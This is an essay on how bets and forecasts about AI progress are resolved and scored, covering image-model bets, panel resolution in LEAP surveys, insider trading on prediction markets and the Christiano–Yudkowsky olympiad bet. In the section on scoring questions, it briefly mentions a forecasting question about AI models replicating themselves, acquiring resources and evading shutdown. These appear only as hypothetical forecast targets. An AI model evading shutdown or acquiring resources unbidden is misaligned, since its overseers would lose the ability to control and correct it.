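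Alexander's readers objected that the pictures weren't right and that his claim was premature. Edwin Chen of Surge AI then had his professional labellers grade the pictures, and they accepted only the one of the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, its surroundings didn't look much like a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

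The bet set a date for the test but didn't say whether a success before that date would end the bet, or who would check. Alexander assumed that an early success would end it and that he could do the checking. If the terms had required Gwern to judge every early claim, or had ruled out early claims, there would have been little to dispute in 2022. The terms also didn't say how to apply "correct in every particular" to doubtful pictures, but that mattered mainly because Alexander was claiming victory with the minimum score.

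The grades over the next three years depended a good deal on who was looking:

| Images from | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A user of the forum LessWrong | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander | 5 |

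The January 2024 grading also settled a Metaculus forecasting question. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Forecasters gave this a 90 percent chance, but the answer was no. They had to predict Chen's strictness as well as the quality of the images, though they had already seen his first ruling. When Surge AI published the new results, the colour of the basketball was again a problem, although some balls were now red enough. The labellers also noticed that the second prompt is grammatically ambiguous about whether the cat or the man wears the top hat. On other prediction markets, where users had given Alexander a 62 percent chance, some commenters insulted Chen.

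By the end of 2024 Alexander could no longer reach Chen. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, using only four images per prompt. Alexander, apparently looking at the same pictures, gave it three because the fox had no lipstick. He was now the stricter grader, but either score would have been enough to win the bet.

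*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes how the bet ended on schedule on 1 June 2025, when GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won", and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. The ball's colour was still debatable after three years, but it didn't affect the outcome, because Alexander needed three successes and would have had four without it.

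Gwern's ruling covered only the terms of the bet. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won "the specifics of his bet", but disputed that AI had therefore mastered compositionality. Alexander's own post includes a harder prompt, about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven, which GPT-4o did not get quite right.

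### Letting a later panel decide

Nobody could test AGI with five prompts. One way around this is panel resolution, also called intersubjective resolution, in which the outcome is whatever a group of people later judge it to be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example from LEAP's eighth survey, or Wave 8, in April and May 2026. It works like this:

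1. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.
2. Each panelist estimates the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. Panelists also say in which year they would expect this, if it happens.
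3. At some later date the panelists judge whether any existing system fits the definition.
4. If more than half say yes, the prediction has come true, and the institute can score everyone's forecasts.

The median expert gave the event an 80 percent probability. If it happens, the median expert puts the chance that it happens by 2039 at 25 percent, by 2050 at 50 percent, and by 2065 at 75 percent. Superforecasters, who were among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments, also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

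With a panel, nobody has to run a test in every office occupation. The panelists can use whatever evidence exists by then and decide sensibly about cases that the definition didn't foresee. But the answer also depends on when the panelists agree. If a qualifying system appears in 2045 and the experts argue about it for five years, the right answer is 2050. The panel's membership will also change. The institute planned its monthly surveys only through 2028, and few of today's panelists will still be participating in the 2090s.

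Summaries easily omit these conditions. The institute's heading for this result stated that most experts expect AGI this century and gave 2050 as the median forecast, leaving out both the panel's vote and the condition "if it happens". A panelist who gave the median answers would put the chance of a yes vote by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and would put it at 50 percent only for a date some years later. The institute also describes AGI differently in a footnote to the announcement, as surpassing "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

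### The 23 percent that was not a probability

The institute had already made a more serious mistake of this kind in LEAP's first report, released on 10 November 2025. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The 23% was actually the average expert's forecast of the share of LEAP's panelists who, at the end of 2030, would choose "rapid" rather than "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of progress.

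Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. Another user, titotal, worked through it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which separates three questions that the institute had mixed up:

- How probable is rapid progress? (The report's main text presented the answers this way.)
- How probable is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? (A footnote described the question this way.)
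- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? (The survey actually asked this one.)

A single belief leads to different answers. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. This person thinks the panel will recognize rapid progress 90 percent of the time when it happens, and will wrongly report it 20 percent of the time when it doesn't. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

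0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

For the percentage of panelists, titotal imagines a panel of 57, of whom 49 will say progress is rapid if it is, and 13 will say so if it isn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, which makes the average the best answer: 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37 percent of the panel. The post gives 20 people and 35 percent, apparently because of a slip in one of the inputs. If the penalty were the size of the error rather than its square, the best answer would be 13 people, because that is the more likely outcome.

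By the same arithmetic, someone who shared titotal's assumptions about the panel and answered "23 percent" would be giving rapid progress almost no chance, since 13 out of 57 is already 23 percent. Those assumptions are invented, so this is not an estimate of what the experts believed, but it shows how far the published figure could have been from their real opinion.

Nobody knows how many panelists answered the question as written. The descriptions of the three scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it.

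The institute corrected the wording in the report and its public announcement, and now says the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid". A copy of the first version on another website still has the old sentence. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show what people had in mind when they answered.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the design on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the institute can't score a forecast without an outcome. He also gave the example of Bob, who will stubbornly say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say still produces useful information. The question was also only one of 18 in the report, and each of the report's five main findings had other support.

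titotal accepted most of this but replied that one number can't separate two beliefs. A panelist who answers 50 percent may think rapid progress is a coin toss that the panel will judge correctly, or may think the panelists will choose at random whatever happens. The proposed remedy is to ask separately for the panelist's own probability of each scenario and for a forecast of the panel's verdict. Only the second can be scored, but the first is what most readers want to know. Wave 8's AGI question at least asks for a probability, though still only for the probability of a vote.

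### Clarify, annul, split or follow a rule

When the terms of a bet turn out to be unclear, the parties can clarify them, cancel the bet, divide the money, or apply a rule that they wrote beforehand. None of these is automatically neutral. Suppose an enthusiast has staked 3 to win 1 from a skeptic:

| How the bet ends | Enthusiast | Skeptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The event happened | +1 | −1 |
| The event did not happen | −3 | +3 |
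| Annulled, stakes returned | 0 | 0 |
| Pot divided equally | −1 | +1 |

Annulling a bet helps whoever was about to lose it. In this bet, the enthusiast has more reason to look for flaws in the wording, because annulment would save a losing enthusiast 3 but a losing skeptic only 1. Annulment also discards evidence. Metaculus ruled its question on the Loebner silver medal "Ambiguous", which did nothing to settle the dispute about chatbots.

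Partial credit is usually unfair. The enthusiast put in three quarters of the pot, so dividing it equally rewards the skeptic for having taken the long shot. Only a ruling of "75 percent true", the break-even probability, would return both stakes, and that is the same as annulling the bet. In a scored tournament, a ruling of "half true" favours forecasters who stayed near 50 percent. With an outcome of 0.5, a forecast of 90 percent gets a Brier score of 0.16, one of 20 percent gets 0.09, and one of 50 percent gets a perfect zero.

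A clarification helps the side whose reading it adopts, so it causes the least resentment when it is made early, before anyone can tell which side that will be. According to Alexander's later account, he and Vitor agreed that robots could stand in for people. This was reasonable because Imagen would otherwise have refused the prompts, but Alexander also used it as his excuse for the unconvincing farmer. On a prediction market, a clarification can move the price as much as news can, and anyone who hears of it early can trade on it.

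Writing a rule in advance lets both sides account for it when they set the odds. "If in doubt, the answer is no" favours the skeptic on most questions about what AI will achieve, so an enthusiast can ask for better odds. Naming a tie-breaker doesn't openly favour either side, but the person named may be unavailable when a decision is needed, as happened with Chen but not with Gwern.

### Traders who already know the answer

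A clear ruling can still be unfair if some traders knew the outcome beforehand. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the traders had inside information.

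OpenAI has since confirmed one case. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a February 2026 WIRED report that the company had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades, so outsiders cannot connect the dismissal to the bets on GPT-5.2. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023, using criteria such as account age, trading history and bet size. Those criteria might also flag a confident newcomer who made one large, lucky bet without inside information.

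In the largest case, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using confidential company data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, after risking some $2.75 million. These are allegations, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* notes. Fortune (2026) reports that the bets were about which people would top Google's list of the year's trending searches. They had nothing to do with AI capabilities, but the case shows another weakness of relying on a named data source, which is that the people who compile the data know the answer first.

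Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi used to court people with inside information because their bets supposedly added a "signal". ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) says that by June 2026 the platforms were racing to curb such bets.

The argument for letting insiders trade has some merit, because they make prices more accurate. But if the price jumps because an employee has seen the release calendar, the jump doesn't show whether the skeptic or the enthusiast reasoned better. An outsider who reasoned well may lose money to the employee. Questions about benchmark scores have the same weakness, since a developer's staff usually know the score before the public does. Two people who bet directly with each other can at least ask about each other's employers.

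## Finding questions on which the two sides expect different answers

A question can test a disagreement only if the two sides expect different answers. If a skeptic and an enthusiast both expect AI to score 90 percent on some benchmark by next year, neither has a reason to reconsider when it does, even if the question has precise terms and an honest judge.

### How far one event should move someone

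Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the update that an event justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds. Someone who gives the fast-progress view a 30 percent chance of being right, and the slow-progress view 70 percent, has odds of 3 to 7. When an event happens,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event on the fast view ÷ its probability on the slow view).

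Suppose the event had an 80 percent chance on the fast view and a 70 percent chance on the slow view. The new odds are 3/7 × 80/70 = 24/49, so the fast view now has 24 chances in 73, or about 33 percent. If the event had only a 10 percent chance on the slow view, the new odds would be 3/7 × 80/10 = 24/7, and the fast view would rise to about 77 percent. The event has an 80 percent chance on the fast view in both cases, so the larger rise comes entirely from its lower chance on the slow view.

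If the event doesn't happen, the same person falls to 22 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

About sixteen independent events of the first kind would all have to happen to shift someone's view as much as one event of the second kind. So an enthusiast with a long list of correct predictions may have shown very little if skeptics would have made nearly the same ones.

A discriminating question is one where the two sides' disagreement leads them to assign clearly different probabilities to the possible answers. If an enthusiast gives AI a better chance of winning a contest only because they know that the contest is easy, the result will reflect who knew more about the contest, not their disagreement about AI.

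### The olympiad bet

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to find something to bet on. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with very fast economic growth before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was more likely. He is the enthusiast here only because he expected faster progress, which he thought would end in disaster.

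Yudkowsky named several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own. One was the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but they struggled to agree on terms because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when the winnings would be of little use to him.

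They instead found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He had raised his estimate after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

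AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. A commenter on Christiano's post said he had confirmed that this counted, and the Manifold market on the question resolved yes.

Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. If his view implies a 16 percent chance and Christiano's implies 8 percent, the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had given that view 30 percent should move to 46 percent. Without a gold medal by the end of 2025, they would have moved only to 28 percent. Christiano had worked out in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit (a doubling of the odds) for a gold medal, and that he himself would earn an eighth of a bit if there was none.

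Even the move to 46 percent is probably too large, because the two numbers didn't follow closely from the two views. Christiano wrote beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He gave several reasons why it said little about the wider dispute:

- He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.
- There was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't show whether extrapolating trends works.
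- Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a jump there wouldn't contradict his belief that progress is continuous in crowded fields.
- Theorem proving had little economic importance, so the result said little about whether huge investment would come before powerful AI.

Winning gold also depended partly on luck in which problems were chosen. Contestants can sometimes win gold by solving four problems out of six. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, thought a specialized program might have solved five of the six problems from 2015 without much general ability. Another took Yudkowsky's side of the bet "for different reasons than him", so a gold medal would have supported that person's view too.

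Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30 to 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if one wasn't. But the result gave the two men almost no evidence about economic growth before powerful AI, a large part of their dispute. After the market resolved, one commenter had "lost track" of the models of the world behind the original disagreement.

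Scientists who test rival theories together face the same difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from one such project, warns that the search for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can end in a compromise that tests something peripheral to the theories. The olympiad bet had a clear outcome and two stated probabilities, but it also tested something peripheral to the two sides' views.

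### Scoring a question before anyone knows the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure in advance how useful a question would be. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether by 2100 AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median forecast was 25 percent in one camp and 0.1 percent in the other.

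In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the two camps "concerned" and "skeptics". "Risk skeptics" is a clearer name for the second camp, because its members doubted that AI would destroy humanity but most of them expected it to become powerful. Their median probability that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90 percent, slightly above the concerned camp's 88 percent.

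The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for near-term questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. They turned 33 of these into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each. Four more detailed questions were meant to take about an hour each. Each participant estimated how likely the near-term event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

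The study illustrates the scoring with an imaginary forecaster, Alice. She gives a catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She also thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will show behaviour aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, in which case she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28 percent. Her two possible future forecasts have to average out to her present one, so without such behaviour her forecast must be

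(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7 percent.

The institute then calculates how much Alice's logarithmic score should improve, on average, once she knows the answer to the near-term question. Rosenberg and colleagues call this the value of information. Alice now expects a penalty of about 0.500 on the catastrophe question, and after learning the near-term answer she would expect about 0.490. That answer would remove about 2 percent of her uncertainty on average, while learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it. They chose a logarithmic scale because they think a change in probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

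The same averaging rule limits how much skeptics of AI risk can expect to change their minds. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that it will later be 1 percent or higher, because that possibility alone would put their present forecast above 0.1 percent.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, takes one person from each camp and compares how far apart their forecasts are now with how far apart they can expect to be once they know the answer to a near-term question. For example, two participants have the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a risk skeptic, puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael puts it at 22.9 percent, so they are 22.7 percentage points apart. The near-term question is whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of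 2030 that leading models can do three things "in the wild": devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that testers conclude this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The study combines their two probabilities for the event into a single probability of about 22 percent. The expected gap, weighted by that probability, is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The reduction is 5.35 percent on the study's logarithmic scale.

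Yael's future forecast still averages 22.9 percent by her own probabilities, so she doesn't expect to become less worried. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the event is less likely than she does, and the calculation includes both of their probabilities.

This was the best question in the study for bringing the camps together. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting its quick and detailed versions together, while the runner-up was the most useful for only seven. Either answer would still leave a large gap between the camps. If the testers reach no such conclusion by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to about 23 percent. If they do reach it, the median risk skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent.

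Some other questions had a bigger difference in probabilities but would be expected to push the camps further apart:

| Question | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, risk skeptics | Expected change in disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown (by 2030) | 25% | 1% | 5% less |
| The computing needed for top performance on a leading benchmark falls 100-fold within a month (by 2030) | 15% | 2% | 1% less |
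| US economic growth averages 4% or more (2023 to 2030) | 25% | 10% | Almost none |
| World economy grows more than 15% in one year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | 5% more |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk (by 2030) | 20% | 3% | 10% more |

(The columns give medians, so the figures in a row can come from different people.)

The two sides' forecasts did not overlap on the question about 15 percent growth. The concerned participants' forecasts ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and the risk skeptics' from 0.1 to 11.2 percent. But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten said it would make them more worried about a catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign of danger to come. A bet on growth would have a clear winner,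 but the two sides could still draw opposite conclusions about risk from the result.

The question about safety researchers fails for a different reason. It was the most informative near-term question for the concerned camp, but seven of the nine risk skeptics who answered it would not change their forecasts whatever the answer turned out to be. The risk skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more, so each camp would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds.

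Questions about AI's abilities were often of little use. Six questions had no value for the median member of either camp, including one on whether AI could write published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself. On a question about AI coding, the median forecasts were 65 percent for the concerned camp and 70 percent for the risk skeptics, so the result would have given neither side much support.

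These scores are rough. There were only 22 participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the rankings could be due to chance. The scores also depend on people knowing how they would react to events they had considered for ten minutes. Nobody estimated the combined effect of several events. Two events that each remove 5 percent of a disagreement might remove much less than 10 percent combined if they tend to happen together. Still, it is useful to ask both sides, before they agree to a bet, what they would believe after each outcome. Christiano did this for the olympiad bet and found most of its weaknesses himself.

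### A good record on the near term

Past forecasting accuracy may not show which side to trust about AI, so it is still useful to find questions on which the two sides expect different answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made both near-term and long-term forecasts, and 38 of the questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

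An excellent record of predicting next year's benchmarks can't show whether the long-term risk is low, as skeptics believe, or high, as enthusiasts believe. People with either view are about equally likely to earn a good near-term score, so by Bayes' rule such a score should hardly change the odds between the two views.

Skill at forecasting may still be useful over long periods. The groups in the tournament differed very little in accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Many of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. On the AI questions, superforecasters and experts often expected similar things in the near term, even though they disagreed about extinction. For example, superforecasters had given the olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, so it surprised both groups.

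A more useful record would cover only questions on which the long-term views imply different answers. It would leave out questions such as the price of hydrogen, because accuracy on them isn't evidence about those views. If the people who expect a catastrophe also expect certain warning signs by 2030, their accuracy on those signs is evidence about their view.

### Is the dispute about outcomes at all?

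The two sides may have trouble finding such questions because their real disagreement is about concepts, or about how institutions respond to technology. In that case, a list of AI achievements would not settle it.

The best-known such dispute began in April 2025 with two publications. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then improves extremely fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to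 understand one worldview while committed to the other.

That July, authors from both sides attended a workshop where they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they failed. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together afterwards, lists what they all expected:

- AI could match or beat the best human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and a single system might do it. They explicitly included ARC-AGI-3.
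- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- "Strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 doesn't favour either side, because both had said such a score was possible. They disagree about how much it matters. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job, while *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.

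In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. A new record on a chemistry test could therefore be real without weakening their argument.

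Claims about institutions also imply predictions about outcomes. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, the time from discovering a drug to approving it should stay long even as the number of promising drugs rises. Someone who expects superintelligence to overcome such obstacles should predict that the time will fall sharply. Both predictions can have a date and a data source. The skeptic and the enthusiast just need to bet on outcomes outside the laboratory, such as approval times, rather than on what AI can do inside it.

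Disagreements about concepts are often avoidable too. Kapoor and Narayanan regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, but most people who use the term would not. The two sides can avoid the term and describe what they expect to see. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk in a popular podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Forecasts can be used to test many of the factual claims, and some causal ones if they lead the two sides to expect different events, but not to settle what "intelligence" should mean or how much risk is acceptable.

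The two sides that wrote the joint statement do disagree about outcomes, but mostly later ones. At the end of 2025, the three from *AI 2027* had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. So each of the three gave at least a 50 percent chance to an outcome that would refute Kapoor and Narayanan's view by the end of 2035.

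Suppose the normal-technology view implies a 5 percent chance of strong AGI by then (a figure chosen only for illustration), and the *AI 2027* view implies 50 percent. Someone who now thinks the *AI 2027* view has a 30 percent chance of being right would raise that to 81 percent if strong AGI arrived by then, and lower it to 18 percent if it didn't. The question separates the two views well, but nine years is a long time to wait. Kapoor and Narayanan also think their framework might survive a more gradual route to strong AGI, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as gradual.

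An earlier test could come from the gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call a "growing chasm". A task is verifiable if success is easy to confirm, for example by running a program or checking a proof. Choosing a worthwhile research question and writing a good paper about it is open-ended. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI automating AI research, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that most tests of this ability use verifiable tasks. In their first open-ended test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

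They plan to repeat the test with better models, and each repetition is a chance to make a forecast. Someone who expects AI to automate research within a few years should expect reviewers to start accepting the papers soon. Someone who expects the chasm to persist should consider that much less likely, even while expecting record scores on verifiable tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan have said that they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general if AI begins to improve itself by automating AI research, so the result would also bear on their broader view of AI.

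Tests of open-ended research are harder to judge. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends long, messy, real-world tasks, with people closely analysing a small number of attempts. One lenient reviewer could change the result, and a developer could blame a failure on the harness. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the reviewers and the harness before betting.

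## Bets and prediction markets on AI milestones

Two people who have agreed on a question could write down their probabilities and wait. People who favour betting think that staking money discourages bluster, reveals what each side believes through the odds, and stops the loser from quietly forgetting the prediction. The best-known advocate is Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who has made dozens of public bets, several of them about AI.

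### What a stake adds

Caplan follows what he calls the Bettors' Oath, which he describes on the blog site Econlib as a promise to bet on any public statement or retract it. Someone who kept that promise couldn't make a bold claim in an interview and then ignore a skeptic's offer to bet against it.

In 2022 the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet on seven AI milestones, described below. One reader predicted that AI would reach none of them by 2026. When another reader proposed a bet, the first replied that they weren't interested in betting money. That reply could mean the reader wasn't confident in the prediction, or only that they dislike gambling. Elon Musk's silence about Gary Marcus's offers to bet is ambiguous in the same way.

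People who accept such bets usually stake small sums. Under a post by Caplan (2016), one reader said his stakes were too small to justify congratulating himself. Another replied that the real penalty for a bad bet is public humiliation. A third disagreed, because the Bettors' Oath includes a promise not to shame the loser.

If reputation is the main stake, the two sides rarely risk the same amount. A professor may turn down a good bet because losing would be embarrassing, while an anonymous forum user has little to lose but the money. The founder of an AI company may gain more from the publicity of a bold prediction than any opponent could win from the bet. A reader of Caplan (2016) quotes a complaint by Tyler Cowen, an economist who lost a bet about unemployment to Caplan, that the ending becomes about "the relative status of the people in question".

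The odds someone accepts reflect their beliefs only if they are betting to make money and don't mind risk. Suppose someone with $100,000 is offered a bet that risks $3 for every $1 they could win, so the break-even probability is 75 percent. If each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them, a common assumption in economics, they would need a 75.1 percent chance of winning to stake $750, but about 86 percent to stake $75,000. A stake large enough to discourage bluster may therefore also distort the odds.

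People also bet for reasons other than profit. One of Caplan's opponents accepted much worse odds from him than an anonymous prediction market would have given. A reader of Caplan (2016) suggested that betting against Caplan had some extra value, like the entertainment at a casino. Remmelt, who bet on an AI market crash, was partly hedging. Remmelt and Marcus explain that Remmelt would give any winnings to somebody who could organize communities against the weakened AI companies. Since $25,000 would be more useful to him after a crash than before one, he could sensibly have accepted slightly unfavourable odds.

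People soon forget most bad predictions, but a public bet makes them harder to forget. Still, one loss is weak evidence of who reasons better. Caplan accepts this and compares a single bet to a tennis match that the weaker player can win by luck. He puts more weight on his own record, which stood at 24 wins in a row in early 2023, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

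If Caplan's 24 bets had been coin tosses, his chance of winning them all would have been about one in 17 million. But bettors choose their bets, and someone who accepts only bets with a 95 percent chance of winning will win 24 in a row about 29 percent of the time. Choosing such bets takes skill too, though some of it is skill at finding people who offer generous odds. A reader of Econlib (2017) also objected that Caplan's wins, which covered many subjects, were less impressive than the same number of wins on one subject.

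### Waiting for the money

Bets about AI can take decades to settle. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that runs to the end of 2044, in which Caplan stakes $5,000 against Karnofsky's $1,000. Karnofsky wins if the world economy changes dramatically, for example by growing to at least four times an earlier size. To someone who can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, $1,000 in 2044 is worth about $415 in 2026.

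Bettors can avoid tying up their money if they trust each other. In August 2026 the economist Ben Moll and three others bet with the philosopher William MacAskill about economic growth. The terms published by Moll (2026) don't require a deposit, and they adjust the payments for US inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll will direct $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. The terms describe the bet as an honour commitment "backed by reputation", so this kind of bet works only between people who have reputations to protect.

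Someone who bets that AI will end the world can't collect if they win. Caplan (2017) describes a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky that avoids this problem by paying the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals hasn't ended the world before 2030.

In effect, this is a loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. If he could borrow elsewhere at 2 percent above inflation, the deal would be good for him only if he thought the world had at least a 35 percent chance of ending. If he normally borrowed at more than 5.5 percent above inflation, it would be good for him even if he saw no risk from AI.

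Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a 2026 version of the bet in which Caplan expects to double his money in less than four years. For the other bettor, that is like borrowing at 19 percent a year or more. Because that is expensive for a loan, accepting it is better evidence that the bettor fears the end of the world than accepting a lower rate would be.

Caplan adds that people who took AI doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom, but less so to someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of it within four years and can borrow at 8 percent. That person should expect to repay 0.8 × 1.36, or about 1.09, times what they borrowed, and will probably still be alive when the debt is due.

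### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt was on social media making fun of exaggerated claims about AI, and Besiroglu proposed a bet in the discussion that followed. According to Be Giant, Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 AI would be able to write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, and Litt staked $750 that it would not.

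Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a market on Manifold, gives the terms along with later clarifications:

- The papers have to be in number theory, and as good as those that the *Annals* was publishing in 2025.
- The AI has to do new research by itself, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- It may use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write one.
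- It has to be able to do this repeatedly, although Litt said that one autonomous achievement as great as proving the Riemann hypothesis would be enough.
- Litt judges the result, as of March 2030.

Litt was therefore ruling on his own bet, but he said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear.

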